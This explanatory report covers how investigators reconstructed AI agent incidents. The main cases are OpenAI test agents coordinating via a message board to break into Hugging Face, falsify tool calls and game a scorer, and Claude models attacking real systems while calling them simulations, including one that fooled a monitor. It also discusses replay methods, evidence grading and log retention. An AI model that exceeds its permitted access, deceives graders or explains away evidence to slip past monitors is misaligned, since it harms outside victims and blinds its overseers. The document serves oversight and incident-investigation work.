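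The messages on an older board are missing from the evidence. OpenAI says they were all erased when it moved to a fresh copy of the server on July 6. METR saw only one transcript from before that date and relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR was missing no critical steps between June 26 and July 6. OpenAI also says it preserved the old server's storage when it took the server offline on July 5, so someone may still be able to check.

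The July 20 copy contained about 20 million files and directories. The agents had begun their messages with "zz" so they would appear at the top of a list, and about 1.2 million entries followed this convention. The investigators and an OpenAI researcher also examined the other 18.8 million and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

### Selecting the transcripts

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which had nothing to do with the board. The company first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as Hugging Face's web address or the vulnerabilities the agents used.

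METR drew 100 messages at random from the board to see how much this set left out. Fifteen were about the attack, but METR could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. OpenAI then tried to trace about 300 messages clearly about the attack, and estimated that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule, selecting every transcript from the ExploitGym test between July 7 and 13 that contained the name of the board's location followed by "zz". This produced 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. With the earlier set, which partly overlapped, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in total.

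The simpler rule worked better because it didn't depend on a theory of how the attack happened. It also included agents that had used the board but stayed out of the attack, which were needed to calculate the share that took part. A set chosen for signs of intrusion would have consisted mostly of participants. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board, or 58 per cent, joined the attack. Among the 533 that were active there around the time it began, the share was over 90 per cent. The difference is probably due largely to agents whose runs had ended before the attack began.

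The larger set also corrected mistakes. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others. They also learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified tool calls.

### Rebuilding the missing times

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time, but the individual actions had none. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent happened to learn the time, for example by running a command that prints the date or by receiving a dated reply from a web server. They used these moments as fixed points and spread the steps between them evenly. If an agent learned the time at steps *a* and *b*, the estimate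 for a step *k* between them is

t_k = t_a + (k − a) / (b − a) × (t_b − t_a)

Suppose an agent sees the time 10:00 at step 40 and 10:10 at step 60. Linear interpolation places step 50 at 10:05. But if the agent spent nine of those ten minutes waiting for a command at step 41, step 50 happened after 10:09. Interpolation gives every step the same duration, so it is most accurate where the known times are close together.

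METR tested the method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so most trials came from stretches where times were easy to estimate. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The reconstructed times were accurate to within seconds for the ten that were fixed points and to within a few minutes for the ten estimated in between.

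Errors of this size hardly matter for events hours apart, but they can reverse the apparent order of events that were close together. The investigators found at least three agents that seemed to have falsified a tool call shortly before the agent whose method spread across the board did so. Those three may have been first but not publicised their work, or their estimated times may be wrong. Estimates near the start or end of a transcript can be off by hours, so even the day of an event may be uncertain.

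### Tracing messages to their authors

Most of the 1.2 million entries on the board were fragments of files. The agents could post only short texts, so they split each file across several posts. The investigators used text pattern-recognition software to group 1,048,169 entries into 5,855 files, an average of 179 entries each, and decoded 4,489 of the files. About 7 per cent of all entries fitted no category, and most of these are probably file fragments too. Counting each file once, the agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files during the period investigated.

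Agents signed their messages with names they had made up, and nothing stopped one agent from using another's. On July 13, an agent admitted on the board that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted response. Because a name didn't prove who wrote a message, the investigators searched the transcripts for the tool call that created it. With the larger set of transcripts, they could find this call for almost any message they tried, which made them more confident that each name usually belonged to one agent.

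GPT-5.6 Sol read each transcript in sections, listed the most important messages the agent had written and those it had read, and matched the two lists. An investigator could then see that one agent had posted an assignment and another had acted on it. This method found about 110,000 apparent messages, more than the board contained, partly because the count included duplicates and messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

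This second method finds only what is in the transcripts that investigators already have, so it can't reveal that one is missing. To detect missing transcripts, investigators can trace messages from the board to the transcripts, because a message whose author isn't among them is evidence of a gap.

### The sequence of events

The two records together gave the investigators a timeline, which they could partly compare with other companies' accounts.

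| Time (UTC) | Event | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| July 8, about 23:00 | An agent sets up the main board | Transcript and board |
| July 9, morning | Agents gain control of an outside customer's code sandbox, which gives them easier internet access | Transcripts and board; OpenAI's report |
| July 10, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials online and posts them | Transcript and board; OpenAI's report |
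| July 11, about 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal data | Transcript and board; OpenAI's report |
| July 11, about 16:00 | Another agent runs commands on Hugging Face's servers | Transcript and board; OpenAI's report |
| July 12, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at once | End times of transcripts |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks the remaining agents out | Hugging Face's account and transcripts |

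*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of its own reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 02:28 on July 9 and 14:14 on July 13. Hugging Face drew them from logs that had accumulated on a code sandbox the attacker used. The starting time fits the transcripts, in which agents took over the sandbox on the morning of July 9.

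Stolen credentials first linked the two investigations. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the link between the incidents doesn't depend on anything an agent wrote about itself.

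The accounts differ on some details. METR reports that the agent found two working credentials on July 10, while OpenAI reports 14 for what is apparently the same discovery. Both could be right if the agent found them in stages, but neither organization explains the difference. Hugging Face referred to "the agent", but the transcripts show about 700 agents. It also believed that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, but most of the agents' reasoning was about how the test was scored. An outside log is good evidence of which actions reached the victim's systems, but poor evidence of how many agents were responsible or what they wanted.

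METR suspects that something outside the agents ended the runs that stopped on July 12, because so many stopped together and METR saw no agent mention a shared deadline. It did not check the ends of those transcripts to confirm this.

### How much the transcripts captured

The investigators measured the coverage of the larger set of transcripts the same way they had measured the first set's. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted between July 7 and 13, leaving out files, and had an AI analyst search every transcript for the action that wrote each one.

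| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ended before the message appeared | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for an unknown reason | 1 |
| Found an agent that had probably written a script that sent the message | 1 |
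| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101, but the figures in METR's text (93, six and one) add up to 100, so the table probably counts one message twice. A script sent one of the three messages that appeared after a transcript had ended, so that message may also be the one in the fifth row.

METR concludes from these counts that the agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contain only a bit over 90% of it. The first figure is higher because the dataset can include an agent but not everything it did.

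Because the shares come from a sample of 100, the table below gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for each, calculated from the exact binomial distribution. The interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample result.

| What the investigators found | Share of sample | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The action that wrote the message | 93 of 100 | 86.1–97.1% |
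| An agent in the set, counting only clear matches | 95 of 100 | 88.7–98.4% |
| An agent in the set, counting likely matches | 99 of 100 | 94.6–99.97% |

"A bit over 90%" is therefore a fair central estimate, although the true figure could be as low as 86%. "Well over 95%" is somewhat stronger than the sample alone can support, since the interval for even the most generous count includes 94.6%. A sample of 1,000 with the same proportions would have narrowed the first interval to about 91% to 95%.

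The resets explain part of the loss. Occasionally, a container (the isolated computer environment in which an agent worked) returned to an earlier state, which also reset the agent's memory and erased the transcript of what had happened since. The resets did not affect the board, so the agent's messages survived there. One agent noticed messages from itself that it didn't remember sending. METR separately estimated, from how often resets happened and how much time each one erased, that they removed 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after the agents found the board, which is consistent with the sample.

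Other transcripts ended too soon. Three of the sampled messages appeared between 30 minutes and about three and a half hours after the last entry in their author's transcript. Even a few such gaps matter, because an agent submits its answer and claims to have finished at the end of a run. The investigators could say a lot about how agents planned to cheat, but not which methods they used when they submitted.

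The percentages are shares of messages on the main board, so an agent that only read the board, or wrote on it once, could be missing with almost no effect on the result. They also exclude messages that agents sent through other parts of the package server and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the messages on the package server, which METR found plausible but did not check closely. Multiplying 95 per cent by 93 per cent suggests that the investigators had both the message and the action behind it for about 88 per cent of messages on the package server.

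### Falsified entries

Even a complete transcript may contain false entries. METR found that an agent had falsified one or more tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts (7.4 per cent), so the transcript showed a command or result that didn't match what had happened. All the cases that METR found were small tests and easy to spot. In the reasoning that the investigators saw, the agents always aimed to deceive the test's automated scorer, never human readers.

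The true number is probably higher. The search missed at least one known case, the agent that had set up the board, and an earlier search for deception found none of the falsified calls. The AI analysts had trouble following background events, and some falsified calls may have been in missing parts of the transcripts.

Many agents wanted to remove earlier entries from their transcripts. They edited log files they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts, which OpenAI recorded through a separate mechanism. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in its real transcript.

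OpenAI, however, writes that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false results in the transcripts it gave the investigators. OpenAI may have been referring to other attempts, or its monitors may read a different log. Neither document resolves this, and a company in this position should state which log it means.

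METR thinks it unlikely that there was also large-scale tampering that nobody noticed. Tampering that removes all trace of itself is much harder than the small tests METR saw, and if agents had progressed from one to the other, some should have been caught partway. Agents would probably also have announced a success on the board, where they shared nearly everything else. The investigators saw no such message, but they say they did not look for one thoroughly.

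The absence of halfway cases is stronger evidence the better the search is at detecting them. Suppose there were ten. If the search detects half of them on average, the chance of missing all ten is about one in a thousand (0.5^10). If it detects only a tenth, the chance is 35 per cent (0.9^10). Investigators could estimate the detection rate by adding falsified entries of increasing subtlety to copies of real transcripts and counting how many the search finds. Without that estimate, the argument is sensible but weak, especially as the search is known to have missed a case.

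The traced messages offer some further support. If agents had hidden a large part of their posting, the board would contain many messages with no matching action in the transcripts. The sample contained at most seven, and resets or early endings explain most of them. Tracing messages can't reveal actions that left no message. To check for those, investigators would have to compare the transcripts with records that the agents couldn't reach, such as Hugging Face's server logs.

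METR also cautioned that sufficiently skilful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript, and that a reset triggered deliberately by an agent would have wiped the evidence. The agents' long run of failed attempts makes such a reset improbable before July 13. After that date, agents gained far more access to OpenAI's systems, and the investigators had no transcripts from that period. Their finding is therefore strongest for the attack itself and weakest for the week before OpenAI copied the board.

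### When AI analysts do the reading

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could read only a tiny part of them. They delegated most of the work to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, at an estimated cost of $400,000 in computing credits. The agents searched the full set for twelve kinds of behaviour, rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis.

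The analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably would have avoided. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. The analysts were also so poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter transcripts that the investigators merged the two categories.

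A subtler problem was that the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-looking description. The first analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound *too* worrying, since the agent had approval from the others on the board. The second review made the error worse because both analysts ran on the same model and shared its bias.

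GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR did not notice any analyst lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed. It expects other errors remain in its findings, and warns that its impression of the agents may be too charitable, or may exaggerate how well they coordinated.

The investigators could not have read everything themselves in six days. Hugging Face faced the same problem, and says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it "detected and dissected" the intrusion largely with its own AI. But investigators can make delegated reading easier to check. An analyst should quote the exact entry behind every claim, so ordinary software can confirm the entry exists. A model from another developer should repeat the most important searches. For questions of intent, the second analyst should see the transcript without the first one's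 summary, and a person should read the passage before anyone publishes a conclusion.

### A template for grading findings

The findings of such an investigation differ greatly in how well the evidence supports them, and a reader can't see this if they all appear in the same confident prose. The investigator can fill in a short form for each one:

```
Finding        one claim, with its time and the agents involved
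Record         the entries that support it, and who controlled them
Second record  agrees, disagrees, or none available
Gaps           missing periods or falsified entries in these runs
Reader         a person, software or an AI analyst, and who checked it
Grade          A, B, C, D or N
```

The grade depends on the record and on who read it:

| Grade | Support |
|---|---|
| A | Records controlled by different organisations agree |
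| B | A person has read the relevant entries in one organisation's records |
| C | Software or an AI analyst produced the finding, and people checked some of its output |
| D | The finding rests on a statement or summary that nobody has compared with the record |
| N | A search found nothing; the entry must give the share of the record searched and, if known, the detection rate |

A finding that depends on a tool result from a run with falsified entries should get no more than a C until an outside record confirms it. A finding about the exact order of events should also get no more than a C if it relies on estimated times that are only minutes apart.

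Applied to the July incident, the template gives results like these:

| Finding | Support | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | The same credentials, server name and storage account appear in both companies' investigations | A |
| One agent set up the main board on July 8 | Its transcript, including its reasoning, and its first messages | B |
| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI classifier's search of all the transcripts | C |
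| At least 96 transcripts contain falsified tool calls | An AI classifier's search and follow-up analysis, with known misses | C |
| An agent ended its own run to gather information for the others | An AI analyst's account, which leaves it unclear whether the agent went through with it | D |
| No critical steps are missing between June 26 and July 6 | OpenAI's assurance | D |
| No agent edited earlier entries in its real transcript by July 13 | A search of transcripts with a bit over 90 per cent of the board activity; detection rate unknown | N |

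A finding's grade can change as evidence arrives. If OpenAI let an outside investigator read the storage it preserved on July 5, along with the transcripts from those days, the finding about the missing period could rise from D to B, or prove false.

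## What recorded reasoning shows about why an agent acted

Investigators can often confirm an agent's action with a second record. For example, Claude Mythos 5's transcript shows that it published a malicious software package, and PyPI, the public registry for Python software, hosted that package for just under an hour. But outside servers don't record motives, so investigators have only what the model wrote to explain why it acted.

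At least three explanations fit the Mythos 5 transcript. The model may have honestly mistaken everything around it for a simulation. It may have reached that view by discounting the evidence against it. Or its view on whether the environment was simulated may have had little influence on what it did. The commands would look the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. An honest mistake calls mainly for a clearer prompt and a sealed network, while the other two cases also call for changes in training. The expected behavior differs too, since an honestly mistaken model should stop when the evidence becomes clearer.

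### How Anthropic changed its account

In its report of July 30, 2026, Anthropic wrote that a misconfiguration had led its models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that real systems were simulations. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It was somewhat encouraged that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real.

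The July report already contained evidence against this reading. It quoted Mythos 5's reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then argued that the internet must be simulated because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities and the systems' clocks showed 2026. The report also acknowledged that Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that a company was real and continued to attack it.

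On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* identified motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions as alignment problems, in addition to the operational failure. In the full assessment of September 9, Anthropic conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. It now attributes their behaviour to *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence selectively to justify their actions, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The transcripts of the three incidents had not changed since July, but Anthropic had since tested the models' explanations in several ways.

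### Reading the chain of thought

Anthropic first read each action together with the reasoning that preceded it. At action 81, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's bot protection looked like the real internet. At action 82, it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, but that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It later mistook the security scanners that installed its package for scripted actors in the exercise.

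These passages show that the model had considered real-world harm before it published anything. They don't show that its conclusion about a simulation caused it to continue. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether stated reasons drive decisions in a scenario where models can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. They removed a sentence from a model's reasoning, let the model continue from that point 100 times, and compared the outcomes. Models often write a deleted idea again a few lines later, so they repeated the removal until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They then measured the sentence's effect as

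effect(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | S and its meaning absent) ‖ p(outcome | S present) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (D_KL) measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had a D_KL of only about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail were the only outcome measured, a fall in its rate from 60 to 57 per cent would give a D_KL of about 0.002. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. An investigator who read one transcript and reported that the model had acted to save itself would probably have been wrong.

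The reasoning can also leave out something that affected the decision. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and chose 40 pieces of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the opening sentences of each into a prompt without the hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had therefore influenced many ordinary-looking steps, so a careful reader of one transcript might find no sentence to object to.

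### Asking the model

Anthropic asked a model about its actions by cutting the transcript at a chosen point, inserting a question from a human, and sampling the answer. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown stronger.

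The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers and 27 per cent of answers described as private notes. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 per cent of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7 per cent. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent. At least some of these answers can't be honest reports of what the model believed.

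The wording of a question can also push a model towards a confession. Opus 4.7 said in 75 per cent of answers that it was authorised to access the real company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one. This shows that the model could apply the right standard when prompted, but it is little evidence of whether the model had considered authorisation during the attack. The internal research model likewise admitted bias, at least in part, every time Anthropic described the bias and asked whether it agreed.

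### Showing the evidence to fresh instances

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. It showed each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate instance of the model. These instances classed 79 per cent of the results as likely to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly classed the results as likely to be real for about 1 per cent of actions, described them as part of a simulation for 72 per cent, and did not address the question for the other 27 per cent.

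The model could therefore recognise signs of a real system, but something in the run kept it from doing so. Bias is one explanation, but the original instance had also read a prompt saying that it had no internet access, and it was reasonable to give this some weight. The fresh instances saw only the result and a direct question about it. The gap between 79 and 1 per cent therefore combines bias with a difference in information, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

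The internal research model had a smaller gap. Fresh instances read 66 per cent of its evidence as real, compared with 31 per cent in the original reasoning. These figures aren't directly comparable with Mythos 5's because they cover only the period when the model was investigating whether the internet was real.

### Resampling with edited evidence

In *resampling*, an investigator gives the model the transcript up to a chosen point and lets it continue from there many times. If the investigator first edits one piece of evidence, the change in the model's behaviour shows how much that evidence matters, without needing an explanation from the model.

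Anthropic resampled Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package. When Anthropic added signs of a real network, such as genuine certificate details, the model said the target might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from about 11 per cent. But it still acted outside its permitted environment in about 45 per cent of continuations, roughly as often as before. This result is hard to reconcile with the July account, because a model that attacked only because of a false belief should have stopped more often as that belief weakened.

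When a tool result included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do so. The belief therefore had some influence, but strong evidence without such a statement wasn't enough to stop the model.

Opus 4.7 responded to different evidence, and its attack seems to have depended on whether it considered itself authorised. It acted against the real company's system in about 69 per cent of unedited continuations, and in 67 per cent when Anthropic added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years. A banner on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information and changed nothing. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the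 rate to zero.

Resampling also weakened the encouraging conclusion about the internal research model. In continuations from the point where it had originally recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It would stop within 500 actions about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.945^50) if each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, but it might continue indefinitely if its decisions were strongly correlated. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

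Editing the model's reasoning is riskier than editing the evidence. When Anthropic began the internal model's next thought with a statement that the environment was real, the model backed off every time, but a neutral opening also raised the rate of backing off, to 14 per cent. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that inserting a sentence endorsing a model's second-choice move could redirect its preference, and that a neutral sentence changed the preferred move in 9.6 per cent of cases. An inserted thought may therefore produce a new decision without showing what caused the original one.

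Inserted text can also have too little effect. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences meant to discourage the model changed little. The model's own sentences, generated at the same point and with a similar meaning, had much larger effects and sometimes eliminated the blackmail. So when an edit fails, it may only be because the inserted text did not fit. That is less likely to explain the Mythos 5 result, because the edited evidence greatly changed what the model said.

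All these replays kept the model's earlier actions in its input, so some of the misconduct may have been a continuation of them. In longer replays, another Claude model invented the tool results, which may not match what the real systems would have returned.

### Analysing activations

*Activations* are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Anthropic used two tools to look for differences between these numbers and what the model wrote. A *natural language autoencoder* produces a paragraph describing an activation. The *template lens* measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word.

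In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. The template lens found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences describing a simulation, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar control text. Both results suggest that the model may have had doubts it did not write down.

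The evidence is weak because the autoencoder can produce made-up descriptions and the template lens gives only single words. Even a plausible description can be ambiguous. The autoencoder's output described the model as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the description may only reflect the text. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own.

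### Comparing the three models

| | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated view of its targets | Part of a simulation | Part of a sealed replica of the internet | A real company that belonged to the exercise |
| Did it test this view? | Never systematically | At length, but it misread the results | Almost never |
| What changed its actions in replays | An explicit statement that the host was real | Explicit statements that the target was real | Signs that it lacked authorisation |
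| Response to challenges | Often withdrew its admissions | Conceded bias at least in part | Conceded that it lacked authorisation |

Anthropic is most concerned about Mythos 5, and the experiments support this. Opus 4.7 made a reckless assumption about permission but stopped when permission was clearly denied. The internal research model used about 50,000 tokens investigating whether the internet was real. When Anthropic replayed that investigation with only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never tried to attack the real targets, but it always looked for others that might be simulated. Mythos 5 continued even when it acknowledged that its target might be real.

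These comparisons cover one main transcript per model, in different exercises. Anthropic also used language models to classify most of the answers and reasoning. It is more confident in differences between conditions than in any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions similarly.

### What the log must contain

Resampling is possible only if the harness saved enough to put the model back in the same position:

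- **The exact input at the chosen point.** This includes earlier reasoning and any summary that had replaced older messages. The harness summarised Mythos 5's history twice. After the second summary, the share of answers acknowledging real-world impact jumped from near zero to about 40 per cent, so a replay using the full history could give a very different result.
- **The model version and its settings.** A later version may behave differently from the same point. The developer also has to keep the old version available, because its name in a log is no use once nobody can run it.
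- **The tool results as the model received them.** If the log contains only "error", an investigator can't restore the wording that the model read or test whether it mattered.

The airline could use this method to find out why its agent announced the $686 refund. An investigator would restore the agent's input as it stood just before the closing message, including the booking system's result, "cancelled", and sample 100 endings. Suppose the agent falsely announces a refund in 70 of them. The investigator then changes the booking result to "cancelled, no refund issued" and samples another 100, and the number falls to eight. This would suggest that the agent had taken "cancelled" to mean that the refund had been issued too. If the number stayed near 70, the investigator would test another explanation, such as the wording of the timeout message.

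The original run shows only that a false announcement was possible, while the 100 endings give an estimate of how likely it was. With 70 false announcements in 100 endings, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 60 to 79 per cent. The replays also need a simulated payment service, because an agent that retries the payment could otherwise send real money.

### A monitor that accepted the agent's explanation

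Biased reasoning can mislead software as well as human investigators. Anthropic's offline monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the activity as simulated. But the monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during that model's attack, even with the reasoning included, perhaps because Opus 4.7 openly described its target as real.

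With Mythos 5, the monitor wrongly treated the agent's claim about its environment as evidence about the environment. A harness can supply evidence separately, for example by giving the monitor a list of permitted addresses and a network log. The monitor could then detect a request to a public server outside the list, whatever the agent had written about it. Developers can also add false justifications to transcripts of known violations and measure how far the monitor's detection rate falls.

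### The case for recording reasoning anyway

Someone could reasonably object that the reasoning did more harm than good here. It contributed to Anthropic's mistaken July account and hid an attack from a monitor, and METR's AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. Reasoning may also become less useful as models change. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Some safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared future models' reasoning could become completely opaque to humans.

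But without the reasoning, nobody could have shown that Mythos 5 considered the possibility of a real attack and argued it away. Anthropic could not have compared the model's reading of the evidence with that of fresh instances, or restored the exact input for its replays. The offline monitor would probably also have missed the internal research model's incident. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI researchers helped write a 2025 paper calling chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents, and that OpenAI credits such monitoring with helping to reduce misaligned behaviour.

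The objection is therefore a reason for investigators to use the reasoning differently, but the airline should still record it with the rest of the transcript and label it as the agent's account. A reviewer can judge the tool calls and the ledger first, then read the reasoning for possible explanations to test. If an investigator concludes that the agent "believed the refund had gone through" only because the agent wrote so, that finding should get a D on the grading scale, even if the refund call and the timeout are both beyond dispute.

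## Keeping records and opening them to outside investigators

Anthropic could replay Claude Mythos 5's attack because it still had the transcript, the model and the settings. A company that deletes its transcripts after 30 days can't replay an incident it discovers on day 31. Companies therefore have to choose a retention period before they know which records will matter. After an incident, they also have to decide who outside the company may read those records.

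### How late incidents come to light

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20 | About a week |
| OpenAI agents access bushfire data on an Australian government website | June 2026 | September 29 | Three to four months |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a stranger's machine | January 2026 | August 2026 | Six to eight months |

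With a 30-day limit, only the records of the Hugging Face attack would have survived until someone looked for them. A six-month limit would also have preserved the Australian records but not Anthropic's, because any run from January was more than six months old by August.

Known delays in discovering incidents are also a biased guide to how long to keep records. A company usually needs the old transcript to discover an old incident, so the cases with the longest delays may never be found. An operator can instead ask how it would learn of each kind of fault. A customer will probably notice on the next card statement that the airline's agent failed to issue a refund, but the airline may notice a duplicate refund only when its accountants reconcile the year's payments. Keeping records of payment runs for 13 months would cover a full accounting year and leave a month to react.

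Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs further investigation. They suggest a longer default for agents that help with financial decisions, can spend a user's money, or handle material about weapons. They cite Anthropic's policy, as of May 2025, of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. A full investigation may be impossible in those cases, so Ezell and colleagues see strict eligibility rules for these agreements as a way to reduce some of the risk.

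An extension should cover more than the run that prompted it. If the airline discovers the false $686 refund, it should suspend deletion for every run on the same version of the harness, because the search for similar cases has not started. It should also ask the payment service to keep its own logs, and make sure it can still run the same version of the model. According to METR, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the July attack and closed it to its own researchers. That may have been a sensible way to contain the model, but METR could not query it either, so it could not run replays like Anthropic's.

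### A storage estimate

The transcripts that METR read at OpenAI were often many millions of tokens long. Suppose a typical long run produces 5 million tokens, and each token takes about four bytes as plain text:

5,000,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 20 MB

At that size, the roughly 1,300 transcripts in the July investigation would take up 26 GB and fit on a cheap memory stick. A company that completes 1,000 such runs a day would complete 365,000 a year. The table gives the cost of storing a year's runs, assuming a price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month.

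| What the harness stores | Per run | Per year of runs | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each message once | 20 MB | 7.3 TB | $146 |
| Each message once, plus 1,000 screenshots of 0.5 MB | 520 MB | 190 TB | $3,796 |
| The complete input to each of 1,000 model calls, at 200,000 tokens per call | 800 MB | 292 TB | $5,840 |

Backups would raise these figures and compression would lower them, but neither would change the overall result. Text is cheap to keep if the harness stores each message only once. Screenshots and duplicated inputs cost far more, so a company that needs to save money should reduce those first.

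Reading an archive with a model costs much more than storing it. If a model costs $1 per million tokens, one pass through the year's 1.8 trillion tokens would cost about $1.8 million, roughly a thousand times the cost of storing the text for a year. OpenAI's review of about 50 petabytes of records also costs far more than storage. Storing those records would cost about $1 million a month at the assumed storage price, and the review costs that much every two days. Storage cost is therefore a weak reason to delete the text of long agent runs after a few weeks.

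### Personal data in the logs

Privacy is a better reason to delete transcripts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for its purpose. People can also ask an organisation to erase their data, with exceptions such as data it needs for a legal claim. The airline can't keep every conversation indefinitely just in case one might prove useful. It needs a stated purpose and a matching retention period for each type of record.

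The airline could delete the text of timetable enquiries after 30 days, unless a tool call failed, and the text of payment runs after 13 months. It could keep the times, statuses and hashes for three years if they no longer identify a customer. A reference such as K7Q2ZD identifies a customer as long as the airline can look it up in its booking system.

Agents also collect data about people who have never dealt with the company. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. A transcript of such a run may be the best evidence of whose data the agent took, but it may also contain a copy of that data. If Anthropic deleted the transcript at once, it might be unable to tell the victims what they had lost. If it gave every investigator the full text, it would spread the stolen data further.

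A company can keep the original transcript encrypted, with access for a few named people, and give most investigators a copy with placeholders for details such as names and passwords. The placeholders should be consistent, so that one customer is always "customer 14" and one password is always "credential 3". If the software replaced every name and password with "removed", an investigator couldn't see that two failed refunds belonged to the same person or that two agents had used the same stolen password.

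For incident reports, which more people read, Ezell and colleagues recommend redacted logs or only the relevant, non-sensitive parts, such as tool outputs that reveal nothing about the user. Users may have some of the evidence, such as their account settings or the permissions they gave the agent, and the company can ask them to share it voluntarily.

### What the law requires

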